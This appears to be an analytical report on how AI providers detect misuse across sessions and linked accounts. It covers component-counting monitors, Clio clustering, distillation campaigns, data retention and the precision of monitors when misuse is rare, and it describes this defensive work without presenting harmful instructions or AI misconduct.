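TurnGate did best, but this is weak evidence for reading answers. Training alone might explain its lead, because the main comparison includes no trained monitor that read only requests. With two of the three models tested, the untrained monitor that read both requests and answers scored lower than the one that read only requests. These monitors also had different instructions, and with those two models the requests-only monitor blocked more innocent conversations as well as more harmful ones. Access to answers probably helps only if a monitor can use them well.

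### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman go further and leave aside what users say. They argue that intent is a property of the prompt, which users can easily reword, whereas an answer or the effect of a tool shows what somebody actually received. Their monitor, Magnet, works in four steps:

1. Experts list the harmful projects they are worried about and the components that each one needs.
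2. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The resulting row of ones and zeros is called a vector.
3. The monitor combines the vectors from all of the account's sessions. A component counts as present if it appeared in any session, which makes the result a union.
4. The monitor flags the account once it has a set fraction of the components for any project.

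The arithmetic is the same for a harmless project. Suppose an expert lists five components of a wedding, and the monitor flags any account that has at least 80% of them.

| | Invitation | Guest list | Menu | Seating plan | Speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Session 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The account has two of the five components after the first session, three after the second and four after the third, when the monitor flags it. The second invitation makes no difference, and neither would 100 sessions about something else. A union keeps the guest list permanently, whereas a buffer might have dropped it by then because it looked unremarkable.

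The record is also small, at five bits per account for this project. A provider could keep it after deleting the conversations, which would help with projects that last longer than a 30-day retention period. But a reviewer would then have no text to check the flag against.

The union doesn't record whether the components belong together. The menu might be for a birthday party, and the speech for a colleague's retirement. An account that stays active for years will pick up components by coincidence. If each of the five appears in 1% of innocent sessions, independently of the others, a monitor that flags any account with three of them would flag 4.5% of innocent accounts after 20 sessions and 98% after 200.

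Real components may be much rarer than this, and a provider could require more of them or let old ones expire. But an expiry date would bring back the problem the union is meant to solve. Grouping sessions by task first would help separate the wedding from the birthday, but dividing a stream into tasks introduces errors of its own.

### How Magnet performed

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other selected from the history the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the harmful projects, then had a model judge those. All three monitors used the same list of components and the same language model.

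They ranked the monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the per-session monitor, F1 is 2 × 0.962 × 0.446 / (0.962 + 0.446), or about 0.61. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.70 because F1 penalises a monitor that does well on one measure and badly on the other.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
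| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table was calculated from its recall and F1. The percentages fit a split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. On that split, the per-session monitor caught 75 harmful cases, compressed history caught 121 and Magnet caught 126. Magnet's lead over compressed history is therefore only five cases and could easily be due to chance.

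Another of their tests, which added up to 25 copies of one session to each harmful history, gives an idea of how much the results vary. Copies cannot remove anything from a union, so Magnet's recall should not have fallen if the model had read the same sessions the same way each time. But it ranged from 62% to 73%, a much wider gap than the three points between the two monitors in the main test. Compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, which supports the view that repeated material can crowd other messages out of a buffer.

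The main test also provides little evidence on whether to read requests or answers. The per-session monitor read the assistant's answers too, so the rise in recall from 44.6% to 75.0% came from combining sessions. A direct test would run Magnet twice on the same histories, once on the requests and once on the answers.

The researchers' definition of harm favours Magnet. A project counted as successful if the user obtained at least half of the items on a list written for it, which is close to what Magnet measures. The harmless scenarios included ordinary conversations from WildChat and failed attempts at the same projects, so someone who tried to obtain something harmful and was refused counted as harmless. A monitor looking for harmful purposes would be right to flag that person, but this test would record a false alarm.

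The harmful scenarios covered only phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet can detect only projects that an expert has already broken down into components, which Isak and Dressman compare to security software that recognises known threats by their signatures. They suggest having software propose new lists of components, but haven't tested this. For now, Magnet would miss a new kind of fraud unless it shared enough components with one already listed.

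### Honest users with the same components

The test didn't include a group of professionals who gather the same components for their work. A company that trains staff to recognise phishing may need convincing examples of it, so Magnet could count correctly and still flag an honest customer. The precision of about 95% doesn't show how often this would happen.

Sun and colleagues tested this problem directly with 91 harmful programming tasks, which needed 365 components between them, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. Five of the eight scoring methods they tried could tell requests for these components from unrelated traffic, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But when they compared requests made for the harmful tasks with harmless requests for the same components, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. (These are the figures after they removed a standard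 opening that had given the harmless requests away.)

The test's design partly explains the second result, because the researchers made the harmless requests by rewriting the harmful ones for innocent contexts. The test still shows that a monitor can be very good at recognising what a request would provide while being unable to infer why the user wants it.

They also tried a monitor that knew exactly which component each request would provide. It combined components from all users, because in their setting the provider could not tell which requests came from the same person. To stop every harmful task, it had to refuse 22% of the harmless requests for the same components. The problem should be easier for Magnet because it counts each account separately, but that doesn't help with an honest professional who needs all the components.

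A list of signs of employment fraud might include a cover letter, a work history, a reference, interview answers and advice on remote work. Both a fraudster and a careers adviser with a dozen clients could receive all five within a week.

The strongest evidence against the fraudster would be a contradiction between the work histories in two letters, which isn't on this list. Magnet would mark "work history" as present in both letters and discard the contradiction. Adding "contradictory work histories" to the list wouldn't help if the letters were in different sessions, because the model reads one session at a time. A monitor that ignores requests would also miss an instruction to invent the applicant, because the finished letter needn't mention it.

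### Monitoring requests and answers separately

A provider can read more than one source. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided conversations with agents into pieces, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled the pieces separately. Their monitor is a small classifier that reads the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. It has one threshold for requests and another for the assistant's work, because harmless examples of the two tend to get different scores.

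Labelling requests and answers separately helps when a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. The request should raise an alert, but the score should then drop so that the refusal can go through. A single label for the whole conversation would not distinguish the request from the refusal.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the monitor detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces. A general-purpose model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7% from the text. The classifier detected a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards, and most detections came before the answer began. This supports Azarafrooz's case for reading requests, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to the monitor.

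These results leave out some of the hardest cases. A language model labelled each piece by answering a set of policy questions. If different reasonable answers led to different labels, the piece stayed unlabelled and did not count in the test. Many of the excluded pieces were probably dual-use requests whose purpose was unclear.

### When purpose returns

The labels in that study already depended partly on purpose. Alfano and colleagues treat developing a software fix as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful, but they treat scanning a network as harmful only if the user has a malicious purpose. Nobody could apply that rule from a list of outputs alone, because the same scan can be harmful or harmless.

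OpenAI has tried to make assistants less dependent on judging a user's purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to keep their answers safe instead of deciding whether the user means well. In OpenAI's tests, this made models safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful.

Purpose still affects how much help is appropriate. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of prompts that present the same task with different apparent intents. A model should help fully when the intent is benign, limit its help when the request is dual-use, and refuse or redirect when the intent is malicious. Models that looked safe on average often behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task.

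Isak and Dressman still want to keep purpose as a separate signal, so that a provider can combine it with the components in different ways for different customers. This seems right, because a list of what an account has received doesn't settle what the provider should do about it.

Suppose Magnet reports four of the five components of a harmful project. The provider could withhold the fifth from everyone who reaches that point, without judging this user's purpose, and an honest user would lose only one piece of work. Banning the account treats the user as a wrongdoer, so a reviewer first has to look for an innocent explanation. The reviewer would need the requests, which may name a client or describe the job, and perhaps proof that the client agreed to the work.

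## Linking several accounts to one operation

A complete record of one account may cover only part of a project. The employment fraud that OpenAI disclosed in February 2025 involved dozens of accounts, so two contradictory work histories for one invented applicant could have come from different accounts. A monitor that follows each account separately would never compare the two histories.

A provider can connect accounts in two ways. It can look for records the accounts share, such as a payment card, a device, a network address or hours of activity, which can link accounts even if they do different jobs within an operation. It can also group conversations by what people ask for, then check whether similar ones come from accounts that belong to the same operation. This can link accounts that do similar work but share no card or device.

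### Shared records

The cases with the most published detail involve distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations.

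| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, shared payment methods, coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

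Some of this evidence links accounts to each other, and some links them to a named company. A shared payment card suggests that two accounts have the same owner but doesn't show who that is. Metadata that matches an employee's profile can identify the company, though a provider can ban the accounts without knowing which company is behind them. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

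Each prompt would have been weak evidence on its own. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which many customers might do. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes larger campaigns:

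| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 for one ten-day stretch |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 for one ten-day stretch |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

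A limit on each account's activity would catch only some of these campaigns. Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could easily match.

Most of these companies reached Claude through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access. A link between two such accounts may therefore show only that they have the same supplier. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

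Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense because a proxy service can replace a banned account. Even banning many accounts at once may not be enough. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

### Half a trillion pairs

Linking accounts is difficult partly because there are so many pairs to compare. One million accounts make

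1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs

If a program wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it makes about 500,000 false links.

Suppose that these accounts include 100 operations with 50 accounts each. Each operation contains 1,225 pairs of accounts, so there are 122,500 genuine pairs. A program that finds 80% of them makes 98,000 correct links, but these are only about 16% of all the links it makes.

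False links also form chains, which group unrelated accounts together. The same can happen when a program divides search logs into tasks. The table shows the results if false links occur at random among a million accounts and the program treats every connected set of accounts as one operation.

| False links per million pairs | Total false links | Accounts with at least one | Largest false group |
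|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1% | A few accounts |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 10% | A handful |
| 1 | 500,000 | 63% | Roughly 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 86% | About 800,000 |

Between the last two rows, the error rate only doubles, but the largest group grows from about 1% of all accounts to about 80%.

A provider can avoid most comparisons by checking only accounts that already have something in common. If it compares each account with 100 others, it checks about 50 million pairs, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 50 false links. The real number would be higher, because accounts that share an address or a card are more likely to look alike for innocent reasons.

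### Offices, families and resellers

An office of 500 people who share one network address contains 124,750 pairs of accounts, slightly more than all the genuine pairs in the 100 operations above. Universities, hotels and commercial privacy services can put even more unrelated people behind one address.

A shared payment card is better evidence, but families also share cards. Suppose that among the million accounts, 50,000 pairs of relatives share a card, and so do 36,750 (30%) of the 122,500 pairs that belong to the same operation. A pair that shares a card then has a 42% chance of belonging to the same operation.

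If two accounts also share a network address, they can be less likely to belong to one operation, because the extra match can be better evidence of a household. For example, if 90% of the relatives and only half of the operation's pairs share an address, the chance of an operation falls to 29%.

The size of a group of linked accounts can help show whether one operation runs them. Four accounts paid for with one card might belong to a family of four, but 200 would not. A company could be paying for 200 staff accounts, though, so the provider also needs to know when the accounts opened, how they are used and perhaps whether the company exists.

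Resellers cause the opposite problem, because one account can contain several people's work. A reseller's account in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. If so, the companies that controlled the accounts had a different purpose from the people who wrote the requests. A provider would need to link the accounts to find the distillation, but would need to separate the requests to work out what any one customer was doing.

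A correct link can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Twenty careers advisers at a university might share a network, a payment method and a house style for cover letters. A program would be correct to link their accounts, since they work together. But the accounts could still resemble those of a fraud ring, because they contain similar documents under many applicants' names. If a misuse classifier has wrongly flagged a few letters in each account, adding the flags together makes the office look more suspicious than any one adviser.

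### Clio

The advisers' problem with classifiers is not hypothetical. Anthropic found that its own safety classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé and job application advice, possibly because the documents contain so much personal information. It discovered this with Clio, a tool for grouping conversations that it announced in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main steps:

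1. Clio extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, including a short summary of what the user asked for.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and the k-means method groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
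4. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts can explore as a map or a tree.

In one public conversation in the paper, a user asked for a caption for a video about small businesses. Clio put the conversation in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", and put that cluster inside a larger one about digital marketing. Nobody had to list these categories in advance. The estimated cost of processing 100,000 conversations was about $49.

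What the clusters mean depends on what the model is asked to summarize. Two requests for cover letters would fall in the same cluster if the summaries describe the topic, but might fall in different ones if they describe the user's prompting style.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it adds several privacy measures. It instructs the models to leave private details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any remaining description that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

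To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio formed small clusters and assigned them to the known categories. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

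Both figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject. The test contained no groups of accounts that belong to one operation, so the figures don't show how often Clio finds such groups.

### Finding a spam network

The better evidence that Clio can help link accounts comes from real cases. In one, Clio found a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but after investigating the accounts, Anthropic concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to obtain sexual role-play. In a third, Clio flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access.

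In the spam case, similar requests led Anthropic to the accounts, but it investigated further before deciding that they belonged together. Investigating first seems sensible, since a popular online course could also lead many people to ask Claude the same question. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. They don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the successful cases don't show how accurate this method is.

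Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate safety version of Clio, which produces results that a few authorised employees can trace back to accounts. Anthropic could not have investigated individual accounts with the research version. The safety version also omits the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. The minimum protects small groups of ordinary users, but would also protect small groups of fraudsters.

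Small operations can be hard to find even without a minimum. The cost estimate for Clio assumes that 100,000 conversations form about 1,000 clusters of 100. If 30 letters for invented applicants fell into a cluster with 70 genuine ones, the cluster's title would probably be something like "Write cover letters". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case of misuse, and that it cannot determine what users intend.

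### Finding classifier errors

To check its classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. It then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of that cluster's conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71.

The most useful clusters were those where the flags and ratings disagreed. Many flags with low ratings suggested false alarms, as with job applications, security-related programming questions, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. High ratings with few flags suggested missed violations, such as translations of sexually explicit text.

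In a sample of 200 conversations, Claude's ratings closely matched human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Claude and the human raters read the same text, so comparing their ratings is better for finding errors in how a classifier interprets a conversation than for revealing a purpose the user concealed.

### Clio since 2024

Anthropic has continued to use Clio for research, including studies of education and the economy, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's users. Stanford and Oxford each received results based on about 250,000 Claude conversations, and the research group METR received results from a similar number of sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic left out data from business customers.

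Wider access makes the privacy measures more important. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted. Anthropic reports that specialists who audited the pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not cover an attacker like theirs. They recommend systems with mathematical guarantees of privacy, which Clio lacks because its designers found them difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions.

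### Combining records and behaviour

A provider can also feed both kinds of evidence into one detector. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, published in September, does this for single user sessions. The detector uses:

- activity, such as the number of requests, the time between them and how many the model refused;
- the connection, including whether it came through a data centre or a VPN (a service that hides the user's network address);
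- scores from other models, such as how unsafe or repetitive the prompts are;
- signs of other accounts, including how many share the session's network address or device and how quickly related accounts registered.

It also receives a summary of the account's activity over the previous seven days. It uses these features to assign each session to one of nine classes: benign, distillation, jailbreaks, bot farms, harmful use, denial of service, stolen credentials, data extraction and misuse of agents.

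Lee could find no public set of labelled attacks on AI services, so all of the data come from a simulation he wrote of an imaginary provider, its customers and its attackers. The simulation produces three sets of labels for the same sessions: the true labels, the verdicts of a careful investigation, and the incomplete and sometimes mistaken labels that a provider would have in everyday work.

Lee measures the detector with AUPRC, the area under a curve that shows precision at every level of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.03 for the true labels.

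| Labels used for the test | AUPRC |
|---|---:|
| The truth | 0.993 |
| Careful investigation | 0.609 |
| Everyday labels | 0.313 |

The detector's output is the same in every row. If it flags an attacker whom nobody has confirmed, that flag counts as a mistake under the everyday labels. Lee concludes that providers who rely on such labels may greatly underestimate how well their detectors work.

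This could well happen in practice, but a real provider doesn't have the first row for comparison. If its detector scores 0.313, it cannot tell whether the labels or the detector caused the low score. The score of 0.993 shows that the detector learned the patterns Lee put into the simulation, but real attackers may behave differently. For example, his simulated distillation campaigns average about 12 accounts, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Anthropic describes.

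The detector uses the number of accounts that share an address as a clue about one session, but it doesn't identify which accounts form a campaign. Lee leaves that to later work.

### How long to keep records

Both ways of linking accounts work only while the provider has something to compare. Suppose that the people running a fraud send requests evenly over 180 days and the provider deletes conversations after 30, the period that Forrester reported for Anthropic's Fable 5. The provider never has more than a sixth of the requests at once. It can compare two requests directly only if they came within 30 days of each other, and about 31% of pairs do. If it kept conversations for 90 days, it would have up to half of the requests at once and could directly compare 75% of pairs.

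In Lee's simulation, confirming a case typically takes 14 to 90 days, with distillation cases among the slowest. These times are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days will often have lost the early ones by the time it confirms the case. It can keep flagged conversations longer, but it won't have flagged requests that looked ordinary when they arrived.

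In its September report, Anthropic argues for retaining data on security grounds. It says classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in dual-use biology, so a provider also needs evidence about the account and its institution, and enough stored data to identify misuse later.

Keeping every conversation to catch fraudsters puts other users' privacy at risk. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, the provider also keeps the conversations from the 9,999 other accounts. People tell assistants about their health, their work and their families. A longer record exposes more of this if someone steals it, a court demands it or the company finds a new use for it. Government access to data was one of the subjects civil society groups raised when Anthropic consulted them about Clio.

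A long record can identify a person and still mislead whoever reads it. One AOL user was identified from her searches, but her searches about illnesses were for her friends. Linking accounts increases both risks because it makes the record longer. It can also undo a separation the user may have made on purpose, such as keeping one account for work and another for questions about an illness.

A provider could compromise by deleting the text early and keeping a smaller record, such as a scrambled version of the card number. This would preserve many links between accounts while protecting privacy much better. But the names and employment dates that could expose contradictory cover letters are among the most private details in them. In an adviser's account, those details belong to clients who may not know the provider has them.

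### Activity that leaves no record

Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations with these agreements from Clio, including its safety version. A provider may still be able to screen such conversations as they happen and keep billing records, but it cannot compare the text later. These agreements protect confidential work at hospitals, law firms and other businesses, but Anthropic says that one reseller platform used a zero-retention service to hide content.

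A provider doesn't see prompts sent to another company or to a model that someone runs on their own computer. If an employment fraudster writes cover letters with one company's assistant and prepares interview answers with another's, each provider has half of the evidence. If the fraudster uses a model on their own computer, possibly nobody else has a record. A provider can't easily tell that prompts are missing, because honest people use several assistants too.

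### Sharing between providers

Providers can recover some of this evidence by sharing what they find with each other. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped it confirm some of its attributions. In September, it described a dating-app fraud that used several companies' models for different tasks, and said it had passed the relevant details to those companies.

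An indicator is a trace of the operation, such as a network address or a web domain. The September report lists several for the dating apps so that any company can check its own records for them. Sharing indicators reveals much less about customers than sharing their conversations would, but it also limits what providers can find together. A matching address can suggest that two accounts are connected, but it can't show that the letters in one contradict the work history in the other.

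Sharing data between providers also creates more chances for false links. Two providers with a million accounts each have a trillion possible pairs between them, so one false link per million pairs would produce a million false links. Checking only for specific indicators from confirmed cases avoids most of these comparisons, but an indicator can go out of date, for example when a network address passes to an unrelated customer.

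A match at a second provider is strong confirmation only if that provider has its own evidence. If both companies suspect a university careers office because its address appeared on the same shared list, they have only one piece of evidence between them. If both ban the office, its advisers lose access to both companies' assistants, and neither company may be able to tell them where the mistake began.

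## Setting thresholds when misuse is rare

A provider that acts on too little evidence can close the accounts of a legitimate user, such as a careers office. Requiring more evidence would protect the office but let more fraud through. The right threshold depends on how many of the flagged accounts belong to misusers, which depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

### From recall to precision

Suppose a provider has *N* accounts and a share *b* of them, the base rate, belong to misusers. A monitor with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* correctly flags *N* × *b* × *r* accounts and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so *N* cancels out:

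precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 0.1% of cases are misuse and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong even if it catches all the misuse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses these figures to show why false positives matter more than missed cases when violations are rare.

False positives also make the base rate hard to measure. A provider could run its monitor on a random sample and count the flags, but in this example a monitor with 90% recall would flag 0.19% of the sample, almost twice the true rate. Human reviewers could check the sample instead, but if one account in 10,000 is fraudulent, they would read about 10,000 accounts for each fraudulent one, and might not recognise it.

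### A million accounts

The monitors that Isak and Dressman tested had precisions of about 95%, but roughly half of their test cases were harmful. If exactly half were, *b* is 0.5 and the formula can be rearranged to give the false-positive rate:

*f* = *r* × (1 − precision) / precision

For the monitor that judged each session separately, this is 0.446 × 0.038 / 0.962, or about 1.8%. The table applies the same calculation to all three monitors, then shows the results for a hypothetical provider with a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. Each of the test's scenarios counts as one account.

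| Monitor | False-positive rate | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision here |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 1.8% | 45 | 17,600 | 96.2% | 0.25% |
| Compressed history | 4.2% | 72 | 41,900 | 94.5% | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 3.6% | 75 | 35,700 | 95.5% | 0.21% |

Magnet, which counts how many components of a harmful project an account has received, catches 30 more misusers than the per-session monitor. It also flags about 18,000 more innocent accounts, or roughly 600 for each extra misuser.

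These numbers are very uncertain. The per-session monitor's 1.8% rate comes from only three false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5%. Some of those harmless scenarios were failed attacks, so ordinary customers might set off fewer alarms. But Magnet's record of an account only grows, so customers who stay for years might set off more.

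For half of Magnet's flags to be correct at this base rate, it could wrongly flag only about one in 13,000 harmless accounts. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's error rate is that low, researchers would need to run it on about 40,000 harmless accounts with no false alarms.

### Adding a second check

A provider can have a second monitor examine the accounts that the first one, Magnet, flags. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the misusers Magnet caught and would wrongly flag 5% of all innocent accounts. If its mistakes are independent of Magnet's, it clears 95% of the innocent accounts that Magnet flagged. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, it clears far fewer.

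Error correlation measures how much two monitors' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent, and 1 if both are wrong in exactly the same cases.

| Second check | Misusers still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2% |
| Error correlation of 0 | 68 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
| Error correlation of 0.25 | 68 | 11,900 | 0.6% |
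| Error correlation of 0.42 | 68 | 18,800 | 0.4% |
| Repeats all of Magnet's false alarms | 68 | 35,700 | 0.2% |

The two middle values come from studies of language models as judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of open models judging the same claims. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies choosing the better of two answers. Neither study tested misuse monitors, so the correlation between monitors could be higher or lower.

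Choosing a different model may help less than a provider hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one cheaper, specialised judge, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

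Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of classifiers built from Claude models, each meant to detect a particular kind of harm. If Anthropic used a second Claude classifier to confirm a flag on the same conversation, the two would probably make some of the same mistakes.

A second check should be more independent of the first if it uses different evidence. A language model and a human reviewer who read only an adviser's letters could both mistake them for a fraudster's. A client's confirmation that the adviser works for them would not depend on how anyone interprets the letters.

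### Matching the response to the evidence

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a mild response. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a misuser, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it does, and *C* the harm the response would do to an innocent user. The response does more good than harm on average if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Magnet alone flags 476 innocent accounts for each misuser, so *H* would have to be more than 476 times *C*. Adding a second check lowers the figure to 26 if its errors are independent of Magnet's, but only to 278 if the errors have a correlation of 0.42.

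| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The provider keeps and analyses more private material | One flag |
| A question about the work | Delay, and perhaps pressure to reveal a client's details | One flag, if the question is easy to answer |
| Human review | A stranger reads private conversations | A flag that a reasonably independent check supports |
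| Refusal | The loss of one answer, or a weaker one | Evidence that the answer itself could cause serious harm |
| Suspension | The loss of the tool and possibly stored work | Strong evidence of misuse, after a search for innocent explanations |

The order is only approximate. A provider may refuse extremely dangerous requests from everyone, but it shouldn't suspend everyone who asks.

Human review also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per account, checking everything that Magnet flagged would take almost 6,000 hours, or about 80 hours for each misuser among the flags. Checking only the accounts still flagged after the independent second check would take about 310 hours. A provider with too few reviewers has to raise the threshold or leave some flags unreviewed.

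In the careers adviser's case, the provider could sensibly start by keeping the letters long enough to compare them. If two letters gave contradictory histories for the same applicant, the provider could ask why. A plausible answer would be weak evidence, but it might point to something a reviewer could check. The provider should wait for that review before suspending the account, unless serious harm is imminent.

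OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination as responses to violations, and says the company considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. In October 2026, OpenAI announced further steps for signs of violence. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

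Waiting for several flagged chats makes sense if each adds evidence. But later flags may add little, because a monitor that mistakes a crime novelist for a dangerous person may repeat that mistake in every chat about the novel.

Some responses affect people's lives outside the product. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also planned to notify parents when a linked teenager's account broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). An appeal can restore an account, but it can't undo a police visit or a family argument. These responses therefore need stronger evidence than a temporary pause does, except where a delay could lead to deaths.

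### What bans and appeals reveal

Published enforcement figures give only a rough idea of how often providers punish innocent users. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The table compares this with figures from two later reports, which were used to calculate the percentages.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals |
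|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. In these reports, Anthropic does not explain the change. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or corrected one error that affected many accounts.

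Reversals on appeal don't give an error rate for misuse detection. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child safety but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

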